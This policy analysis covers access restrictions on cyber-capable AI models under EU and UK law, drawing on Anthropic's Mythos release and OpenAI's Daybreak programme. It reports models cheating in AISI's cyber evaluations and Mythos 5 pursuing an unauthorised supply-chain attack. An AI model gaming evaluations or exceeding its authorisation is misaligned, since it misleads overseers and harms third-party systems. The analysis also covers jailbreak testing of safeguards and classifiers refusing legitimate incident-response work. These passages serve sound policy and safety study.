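# Access restrictions for AI models with offensive cyber abilities under EU and UK rules

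## What an access restriction is and which rules could impose one

An access restriction is any limit on who may use an AI model, what they may use it for, or in what form they may use it. Some models can find flaws in software, write code that exploits those flaws, or carry out the steps of an intrusion into a computer system. This offensive cyber ability is dual-use because companies can use it to find weak points in their own systems, while criminals can use it to attack those systems. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading US developers, each limited who could use their strongest models for this work.

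So far developers have mostly made these choices alone. According to the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), "provider-specific and often non-European decisions" increasingly govern access to such models. Governments therefore worry both that a developer might let too many people use a dangerous model and that it might shut out the hospitals, banks and power companies that need the model for defence. EU law does more to prevent reckless release than exclusion, and UK law does little to prevent either.

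### Finding, proving and repairing a flaw

Anthropic released its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a free program library for reading and writing video that nearly every major service handling video relies on. The researchers put the program and its source code in a container, a sealed-off environment with no internet connection, and asked the model to find a security vulnerability. In a typical run, the model reads the code for possible flaws, runs the program to check them, and repeats this as often as it needs to. It then either reports that it found nothing or produces a bug report with steps to reproduce the fault.

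FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each block of the picture. Table entries can go up to 65,535, and the code uses that value to mean "no slice owns this block". But the slice counter has no upper limit, so a frame with 65,536 slices contains one numbered 65,535. FFmpeg then mistakes an empty position for a real neighbouring block, writes outside the memory it should be using, and crashes. Nobody noticed the flaw because ordinary video has only a handful of slices per frame.

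A video file that reliably causes the crash proves that the flaw is real. Tools can detect this kind of memory error automatically, so Carlini and colleagues could reject false reports with little dispute. The repair is then small, such as making the program refuse frames with that many slices. Software can also make repairs. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest for systems that find and patch flaws in open-source software. Team Atlanta's system won, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest, describes the entries as fully autonomous.

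The maintainer needs the crashing file to test the repair, but an attacker could use the same file as a starting point for an exploit. Turning a crash into a working exploit takes more work, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard with this flaw, though the model managed it with others. They had not trained the model to write exploits. The ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, which also made the model better at patching. A developer therefore has no obvious way to release only the defensive skill, and has to restrict who can use the model and for what.

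### The forms of restriction

The table runs roughly from the weakest form to the strongest.

| Form | What the developer does | Who enforces it | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage terms | Forbids attacks in the contract | The developer, usually afterwards, by closing accounts | Very little |
| Safeguard classifier | Runs a program that screens requests or answers and blocks or flags those it judges harmful | The developer's software, automatically | Refusals of honest security work |
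| Identity checks | Asks for proof of who the user is before opening some functions | The developer, or a cloud company that resells the model | Paperwork, waiting, loss of anonymity |
| Vetted organisations | Admits only organisations it has checked or picked | The developer | Those outside the list go without |
| Private parameters | Keeps the trained numbers that make up the model on servers it controls | The developer, through its own security | Users must send their data out and cannot freely adapt the model |
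| Delayed release | Holds the model back for a time, or opens it to wider groups in stages | The developer | Months without the best tool |
| No release | Keeps the model in-house | The developer | All outside defensive use |

Keeping a model's parameters private is one restriction in the ranking, but most of the others depend on it. Classifiers, identity checks and vetting only work while the developer or its partner runs the model. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, a user can remove the classifier and skip the checks. That leaves only the licence terms, which no technical control enforces.

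Every row also lists the developer as enforcer, and the developer usually writes the rule as well. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an industry body of leading AI companies, reports that each member firm has published a framework naming advanced cyber threats as a key risk. In these frameworks, the firm sets the level of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards and decides whether a model has reached it.

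A classifier can block honest users, as happened in July 2026 after an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff tried to analyse the attacker's log of more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines. This is one company's account of one incident, and Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. But any incident responder could face the same problem, because they all have to paste in the same sort of material. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on when to release model parameters, accordingly says that a model host should measure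 refusals of legitimate incident response, among other things, and lists emergency access for people with credentials as one control it could offer.

Vetting spares approved users from wrongful refusals but excludes everyone else. According to *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, Anthropic's programme began with 12 large technology firms as launch partners, while OpenAI's admits vetted companies and independent security professionals. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, objects to tiered access altogether. It argues that the approach prevents unselected defenders from scanning their own code, while attackers can still get capable models elsewhere.

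How much that objection matters depends on timing. Just Security, a law and policy journal, accepts that restricting release "only buys time", since rival developers are likely to reach similar abilities and Chinese companies have repeatedly matched US models within months. But Anthropic wanted that time, and Carlini and colleagues present the limited release as a way for defenders to start work on the most important systems before similar models spread. Excluding people from access may be worth it if defenders repair a lot in those months, but it achieves little if they don't.

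There is some reason to fear the latter, because a small water company could get on the list and be no safer. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, pointed out that neither company had a concrete plan for turning access into working defence at the organisations that need it most. IAPS notes that many critical defenders lack the expertise and resources to use such a model.

Advocates of restriction generally want some users to keep access to a model. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* proposes promoting wide access to lower-risk abilities, managing access to medium-risk ones, and denying access to the highest-risk ones by default. Selected defenders would keep access even to the highest-risk abilities.

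### Four things a law can do

When people call for "regulating access" to these models they can mean four quite different legal powers.

A law can require a specific access restriction, such as identity checks, or it can require the developer to reduce the model's risk and let the developer choose how. In the second case, a developer could comply by using good classifiers, without vetting any users.

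A law can require the developer to let a public body examine the model. This changes nothing for users, but it gives the state its own evidence about what the model can do. Without that evidence, officials have to rely on the developer's claims when they use any other power.

A law can require the developer to give access to certain users, such as national cybersecurity agencies or power grid operators. This requirement could conflict with a duty to restrict access. Someone would have to decide which users qualify and who is responsible if an admitted organisation leaks its credentials.

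Finally, a law can forbid release, either by requiring the developer to get permission first, as with medicines, or by letting an authority withdraw a model from the market afterwards. The difference matters a great deal for open-weight models, because withdrawing a model does not remove copies people have already downloaded.

Actual proposals combine these powers. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* reports a call for a UK regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for public release, and intervene when it identifies harm. As summarised, the proposal does not give defenders a right of access. The Commission plans to issue guidance to developers on which European organisations they should give access to, but its Action Plan states that the guidance will not create new obligations for developers.

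### The two legal settings

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, sets binding duties for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which others can build into many products. The heaviest duties fall on providers, the companies that develop these models and place them on the EU market, when a model carries systemic risk. This means large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, including misuse for cyberattacks. Providers must assess and reduce that risk, and they can show that they do so by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, whose AI Office supervises these models, has been able to demand information, ask for access to a model to evaluate it, and issue fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. It can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model (European Commission, *Article 93*). Providers do not need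 the EU's permission before releasing a model. Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, where EU law does not usually leave the decision to the company, and wants the same for the riskiest AI models. The Act also does not give defenders a right to access a restricted model.

The UK has no statute aimed at these models. It relies on the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models by agreement with their developers. AISI cannot legally compel a company to share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). Cooperation has sometimes worked quickly. Farrell notes that AISI published its tests of Anthropic's restricted model within six days of the announcement, but credits the EU with enforcement power that Britain lacks. The King's Speech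 of May 2026, which set out the government's bills for the session, did not mention further regulation of AI, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee included both "lack of statutory powers for model access" and the "power to stop" in its list of gaps.

### Why the EU's cybersecurity laws do not settle access

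Two other EU laws also concern cybersecurity. One, the *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), governs "products with digital elements", which are software and hardware products and any remote processing they need to work. A manufacturer may sell such a product only if it meets security requirements and the manufacturer has a process for handling flaws. The requirements address how easily someone could break into the product, not what a buyer could break into with it, so a model that is very good at attacking other systems could pass. Many hosted models may fall outside the Act anyway, because it excludes cloud services that are not part of a manufacturer's product.

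The Cyber Resilience Act affects what happens to the flaws that models find. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick, reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and most other duties start on 11 December 2027. The reporting duties cover severe incidents and flaws that a malicious actor has already exploited, so they do not apply to a flaw that a defender's model finds and nobody has yet exploited.

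The European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022) governs organisations rather than products. Member states must make operators in sectors such as energy, transport, banking and health manage the risks to their own networks, including by handling vulnerabilities and controlling who can reach their systems. After a significant incident, an operator has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. These duties give a hospital or grid operator a strong reason to want the best model for finding flaws, but the directive does not require the company that has the model to give them access.

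The directive also covers cloud computing services, so it may apply to some companies that host AI models. Covered companies must protect the systems they use to provide their services, and limit the effects of incidents on customers and on "other services". The phrase "other services" probably doesn't create a duty to screen customers who might attack someone else, because the measures the directive lists concern the company's own security, and none of them mentions vetting customers.

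## Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. About two weeks earlier, a misconfigured publishing system had exposed a company blog post that called the model "a step change" in AI performance, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

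Anthropic said it held the model back because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model chained several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the machine. Maintainers had patched these examples before the announcement. For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that lets it prove later what it knew without revealing the flaw now.

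Anthropic also published a 244-page system card, a technical account of the model's abilities and risks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that this was the first system card the company had issued for a model it was not offering commercially.

### Who got in, and on what terms

Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. The programme had eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (the usual count of twelve includes Anthropic itself). Over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

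Members could scan their own code and open-source code. Anthropic also expected them to do penetration testing, which is attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to see whether the attack works. So the programme restricted who could use the model much more than what they could do with it. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Once the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). Members agreed to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

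Anthropic made a wider release of Mythos conditional on better safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try them first on an upcoming Opus model that posed less risk than Mythos. The announcement set no date and no test that the safeguards had to pass, so Anthropic would decide for itself when they were good enough.

### What AISI measured

Most of this was Anthropic's own account of its product. AISI published an outside check that month, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The evaluation began with capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a prepared target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. On expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, averaged over five runs with up to 50 million tokens each. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped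 Up to Be?* points out that Mythos Preview stood out less on easier tasks, since its score of more than 85% at apprentice level was close to that of several other leading models.

The models differed more on a longer exercise. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a full attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to takeover of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary IT part, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack the industrial part.

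These networks were easier targets than most real ones. They had no human defenders or defensive software, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI had also given the model access to the network and told it to attack. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. In July, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations, which is another reason to treat the exact rates with caution.

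AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

### How fast the ability doubles

The same post estimates the speed of progress. AISI times human experts on a set of self-contained hacking tasks, or asks experts for an estimate where it has no timings. It then works out how long a task can be, in human time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. AISI then fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models of each period.

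In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which raised the implied yearly growth from about 2.8-fold to about 5.9-fold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the faster trend. AISI could not tell whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a steeper trend, partly because its test has only six tasks that take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

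AISI's latest update on the rate, *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), shows that the result depends heavily on how many tokens the tester allows per task. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models could handle tasks of roughly 2 hours, and with 50 million, roughly 14 hours. For models from the past year, the higher limit also makes the trend about 60% steeper. AISI did not convert this into a new doubling time. Applying it to the 4.7-month figure would give roughly three months, but this is only a rough guide because the two curves cover different periods.

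Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested models with the help of ten security professionals and estimated that AI's offensive cyber abilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. At any of these speeds, a rule that named particular models or set a fixed test score would probably be out of date within a year.

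### How the release widened

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that places in Glasswing were scarce and that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. The EU also had to negotiate for access. On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including operators in power, water and healthcare. By then the first members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also explains that everyone else still had to wait because a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

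One week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and called its safeguards robust enough. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier statement, though a partial explanation is that the earlier one called for safeguards that were both strong and precise, while Fable's were strong but rather imprecise. Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that they would catch some harmless requests, and says it accepted this in order to release the model quickly.

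Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable's safeguard classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. An older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests, and the user gets a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The cyber classifiers cover reconnaissance and movement through a network as well as exploits, and in Anthropic's tests Fable made no progress on such tasks with these classifiers on. Mythos 5 is the version with the cyber safeguards lifted, and at first it was available only to existing Mythos Preview users.

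The evidence for the safeguards was fairly good but incomplete. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for the weaknesses they find, and found no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that makes the model behave as if it had no safeguards. Another outside tester sent Fable harmful cyber requests, some using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none of them. But AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic accepted that some jailbreaks would probably always remain and aimed to make them take enough time and resources that they could be caught in time. AISI had no power to delay the release over its finding, so the decision was Anthropic's.

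On 12 June Anthropic suspended both models under a US export-control directive. It later restored Fable 5.

In August Anthropic tried a different approach, giving people the model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access poses the greatest danger because it lets an attacker steer the model. Anthropic therefore built Mythos 5 into Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Customers cannot ask it for an exploit. Anthropic also began working with security companies to build the model into their products in the same way.

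Anthropic then released Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners on 1 September. Some Fable users could expect roughly 60% fewer interruptions to security work per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic had commercial reasons to loosen the filters. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that the interruptions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude.

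On 6 October Anthropic opened a broader vetted-access scheme, which now covers Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, and Glasswing's members move into the highest.

| Tier | Work it opens | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
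| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individual applicants must show government ID and describe their security work. Organisations seeking the upper two tiers must also attest that they carry out background checks and control the devices their staff use. Every tier forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working) and physical damage, among other things.

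In six months, Anthropic's staged release of Mythos went from about fifty chosen organisations to a form that independent researchers can use to request access. Most steps came with a new way of limiting the risk: classifiers for the public version, then products that return only results, then identity checks and caps on users. A regulator could write steps like these into a rule, but would find it harder to copy the decision to move from one to the next, because Anthropic never published a measurable condition for that.

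Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw a member's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. The EU and the UK government have no stated role in that review, even when a European team needs this tier to test its own country's power grid.

Vetting users does not control what the model does once they have it, either. AISI is about as trustworthy as any user a vetting scheme could admit, but during an incident at the institute, Mythos 5 pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack (one that goes through software or suppliers the real target relies on). AISI published an inquiry in October into why the model did so.

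Generally available models have caught up with the one Anthropic first withheld. On CyScenarioBench, a test of start-to-finish attacks, Mythos Preview scored 29.2% and Mythos 5 scored 36.7%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, 76.3% for Mythos 5.2, and 67.6% for Opus 5.5, a generally available model, with its safeguards off. If the test has stayed comparable, the public can now use a model that scores more than twice as high as the one Anthropic withheld in April as too dangerous to release. Classifiers keep most users from that ability, so if someone finds a reliable way round them, the vetting in the table above matters much less.

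### Was the restriction needed?

Anthropic wanted to give defenders time. In June it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, some perhaps without safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* similarly treats the lag between closed and downloadable models as preparation time for defenders who can use the closed ones. If anything, Anthropic's estimate was slightly too long. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a model whose weights came out in November matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks.

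Some sceptics replied that Mythos Preview was never far ahead of other models. AISI found that GPT-5.5 performed at a similar level, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and GPT-5.5's launch had brought no wave of disasters. Others doubted that finding the flaws required a model like Mythos Preview. AISLE, a security startup, claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

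Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) is the most careful attempt to answer the question in its title. It usefully assesses Mythos's ability to find flaws separately from its ability to write exploits.

The evidence on exploits favours Anthropic. Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The intervals overlap, so the size of the lead is uncertain. Epoch AI thinks the two models looked equal partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both were near the top score on several older tests. AISI's results fit this explanation. The first version it tested completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as did GPT-5.5,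 and the newer version completed it in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be luck, but the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which GPT-5.5 did not.

The sceptics have a better case on finding flaws. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations and found that the number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Mythos Preview may account for less of this rise than it appears to, because Anthropic was handing out up to $100 million in credits at the same time, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent that much on running them.

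Curl, a widely used code library for transferring data, provides a fairer test. Its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners over it. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. But curl is a single, unusually well-checked program, so this result can't show how the model performs on neglected code, where most of the danger probably lies. AISLE's claim is also limited, because recognising a flaw that Mythos Preview has already found may be much easier than finding it in a large program with no hint of where to look.

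Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws came mainly from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. It attributes the fewer false alarms partly to the model's skill at writing exploits, which let it check its own findings.

This makes the restriction look better justified for exploits than for scanning. If cheaper models can find many of the same flaws, keeping the scanner from ordinary defenders hindered them while denying attackers little. Claude Security, which has used Mythos 5 since August, comes close to restricting only exploits, because it lets customers scan but doesn't give them the exploits. Anthropic could perhaps have offered something similar in April, although it would have had to build and test the product first.

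There is little evidence on how much defenders repaired in the time they gained. Glasswing's members had found 10,000 flaws by June, but Anthropic said that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching them. CyberScoop cites a joint report by three security bodies, which concluded that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to move faster than defenders can patch. CyberScoop also reports that users of Claude Security patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks in the spring, but they used Opus 4.8, which was already available to anyone.

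## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and the problem of telling defence from attack

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI let people apply, checked who they were, and relaxed its safeguards for those it approved, whereas Anthropic at first picked the organisations that could use its model.

OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber because a request often doesn't show what the user wants the answer for. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". That person may want to fix the flaws or to exploit a system that runs the code. Safeguards that react to such requests therefore hinder legitimate work.

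OpenAI trains its models to refuse some requests, and its safeguard classifiers block others. OpenAI can switch off the classifiers for users it has vetted, but removing the trained refusals requires a differently trained model. This is why the programme has produced a series of specialised models.

### From a pilot to two tiers

In April, a week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The software developer Willison (2026) noted that individuals could prove their identity with a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processed. Users in the highest tiers could ask for GPT-5.4-Cyber. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), this version of GPT-5.4 refuses fewer security tasks and can analyse a compiled program without its source code, which helps people who study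 malware.

In May, OpenAI followed with GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the company trained the model mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable than the ordinary GPT-5.5. CyberMaterial reported that OpenAI later gave an updated version to only about 30 partners.

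In August OpenAI split the programme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as code review, malware analysis and incident response, while Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks and exploit writing. OpenAI also added GPT-5.6-Cyber to Red, and this time it trained the model to be more skilled as well as to refuse less often.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of what each access level unlocks. OpenAI wrote a set of advanced requests, such as for chains of exploits or ways to bypass a login, and counted how often each model answered. GPT-5.6 Sol, then its leading general-purpose model, answered 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.5-Cyber answered 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95.0%. Blue access makes little difference because it lifts the classifiers, but Sol's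 training still makes it refuse. The figures come from OpenAI's own test and measure how often a model answers, not whether its answers work.

The newest model in the series, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on 5 November. OpenAI rates it Critical, the top level of cyber risk in its safety framework, up from High for GPT-5.6-Cyber (Riley, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, 2026). OpenAI says its researchers used the model to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown (Shao, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, 2026). Irregular, an outside security lab, found GPT-6 Cyber broadly comparable to the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra, apart from better results on long tasks with many steps.

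The table shows the levels as OpenAI currently describes them.

| Level | Who can apply | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Anyone | General-purpose models with full safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Adults, companies, governments | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on newer models too, including GPT-6.2 Astra, plus GPT-5.6-Cyber |
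| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations, with separate approval | GPT-6 Cyber |

An independent researcher who passes every check is still subject to the full safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship. Lifting them requires Red approval, which individuals can't apply for, although OpenAI says it has made some exceptions. As recently as August, OpenAI described both tiers as open to approved individuals.

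### Checks, monitoring and removal

An individual needs a paid account, an identity check and a physical security key, a small device that proves the owner is present at login. An organisation fills in a form and completes a business check with Persona, and OpenAI then decides whether it is suitable. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* lists further conditions for the riskier levels. Red customers must use single sign-on, which lets an employer control all its staff's logins in one place. By default, software can call GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses the customer has registered.

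Most of these conditions protect against account theft. A criminal who takes over an approved account gets all the access that came with the approval, so identity checks are effective only if the login is secure.

Customers may use Daybreak only for their own internal security work, on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They can't build it into a service for others, and OpenAI directs firms that want to do this to a separate partner programme. Small organisations often buy their security from outside firms, so they may depend more on that partner programme than on Daybreak.

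OpenAI continues to screen users after approving them, and it may still block a request or pass it to another model. In May, its safeguards for vetted users blocked credential theft, the spreading of malware and attacks on third parties. Screening and later investigation work best when OpenAI can see the requests, but some business customers have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not keep their data. OpenAI warned in April that these customers might get less access to its most permissive models, and it now generally requires an additional safety set-up before they can use GPT-6 Cyber.

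The participant terms give OpenAI wide powers to remove a customer and describe no appeal. Giving false information on the form is a material breach, and so is failing to report a change to that information. Customers may not share their credentials with third parties. OpenAI may also suspend or end access "in its sole discretion" and without a refund whenever it thinks this is necessary for the safety of its services or its business.

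Individuals can also lose access for technical reasons, such as turning off a required security setting. OpenAI tells rejected applicants that its support staff can't overturn a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. It also admits to a fault in its verification process, after which it removed some individuals from Blue and asked them to apply again. It apologised but did not promise to readmit them. Losing access like this during an incident could harm a hospital as much as a wrongful refusal, and the contract offers little protection against such a loss.

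### Open applications and hand-picked lists

In the spring, Neowin described OpenAI's approach as the opposite of Anthropic's, because OpenAI was opening its security model to thousands of people. OpenAI presented this as a matter of principle, saying it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted clear, objective criteria for access, with as much automation as possible.

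Open applications suit people whom nobody would think to invite, such as a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program. They also make it harder for a company to favour its friends. But the provider has to check thousands of strangers, any of whom might be lying or lose control of an account. A provider that hand-picks fifty organisations can speak to each of them and learn what normal use looks like.

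OpenAI has used both methods, relying more on selection as its models become more permissive. It offered the least permissive level to thousands, the June version of GPT-5.5-Cyber to about 30 partners, and GPT-6 Cyber first to a select group. When assessing applications, it considers, among other things, the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". This is a judgement about how useful someone would be, which is hard to reconcile with the promise of objective criteria. Anthropic has moved the other way, from hand-picking organisations to vetting applicants. Google, too, gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber safeguards.

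These companies also want customers. Shao describes GPT-6 Cyber as part of OpenAI's push to sell security tools to businesses, and a customer whose requests are repeatedly refused may go to a competitor. This gives OpenAI a reason to reduce wrongful refusals, which helps defenders, but also a reason to approve doubtful applicants. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to helping defenders of essential services, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, and the money covers training and technical support as well as subsidised access. The training and support at least address the complaint that a small water company could gain access and be no safer.

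### One request from two kinds of user

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on giving defenders better access, compares typical offensive and defensive abilities and finds that they overlap heavily. This overlap makes it hard for OpenAI to tell a defensive request from an offensive one, so vetting matters more.

In May, OpenAI published an example in which a user asks for a proof of concept, meaning code that demonstrates a flaw by exploiting it, and a short accompanying document. The example uses a real flaw, made public in December 2025, in React Server Components, part of a popular toolkit for building websites. The flaw lets an attacker run code on someone else's server without logging in.

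With its default safeguards, GPT-5.5 either flagged the chat or offered something less dangerous, such as a scanner that checks which version a site is running. For a vetted user, the same model wrote the exploit, a vulnerable server to test it on, and the document. OpenAI now recommends that new business customers use this request to check that their access works.

The wording was the same both times, so OpenAI can't have used it to decide which user to trust. As with the FFmpeg crash file, a defender may need the exploit to test a repair, while an attacker wants it to attack servers whose owners haven't yet made the repair. The attacker can also copy the way a defender writes and claim that the work is authorised.

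The wording does show how much harm the answer could do. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue that providers should decide on this basis and give little weight to what users say about their intentions. They rate a request on how much it contributes to an attack, how risky that attack is, how technically complex the work is, how much the answer helps defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for such things. The React request would probably rate high on both attack and defence. Under the framework, a provider must write down how it trades the two off, which is better than banning whole topics, but the choice is still hard for a request like this one.

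An identity check helps OpenAI establish whom to hold responsible. It deters attackers who need anonymity and makes it harder for banned users to return under a new email address. But it is little help in predicting what a person will do next. A security professional may also commit crimes, and a hacker who works for a government may have a real company and valid papers. OpenAI acknowledges in its application form that it does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse. The checks also exclude people for reasons unrelated to their intentions, since Daybreak is not available in every region.

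Permission to attack the target would be more informative, because it is usually what makes a penetration test legitimate. It doesn't help with the React request, since anyone can set up their own vulnerable server and attack it, but it matters when the target belongs to someone else. In a follow-up example, the user asked to run the exploit against a live address. GPT-5.5 declined even for a vetted user, while GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack and ran it successfully on a test service. A provider could ask customers to prove they control a website, for instance by putting a code on it. But a consultant's permission is in a contract with a client, often limited to certain systems and dates, and the model can't verify it.

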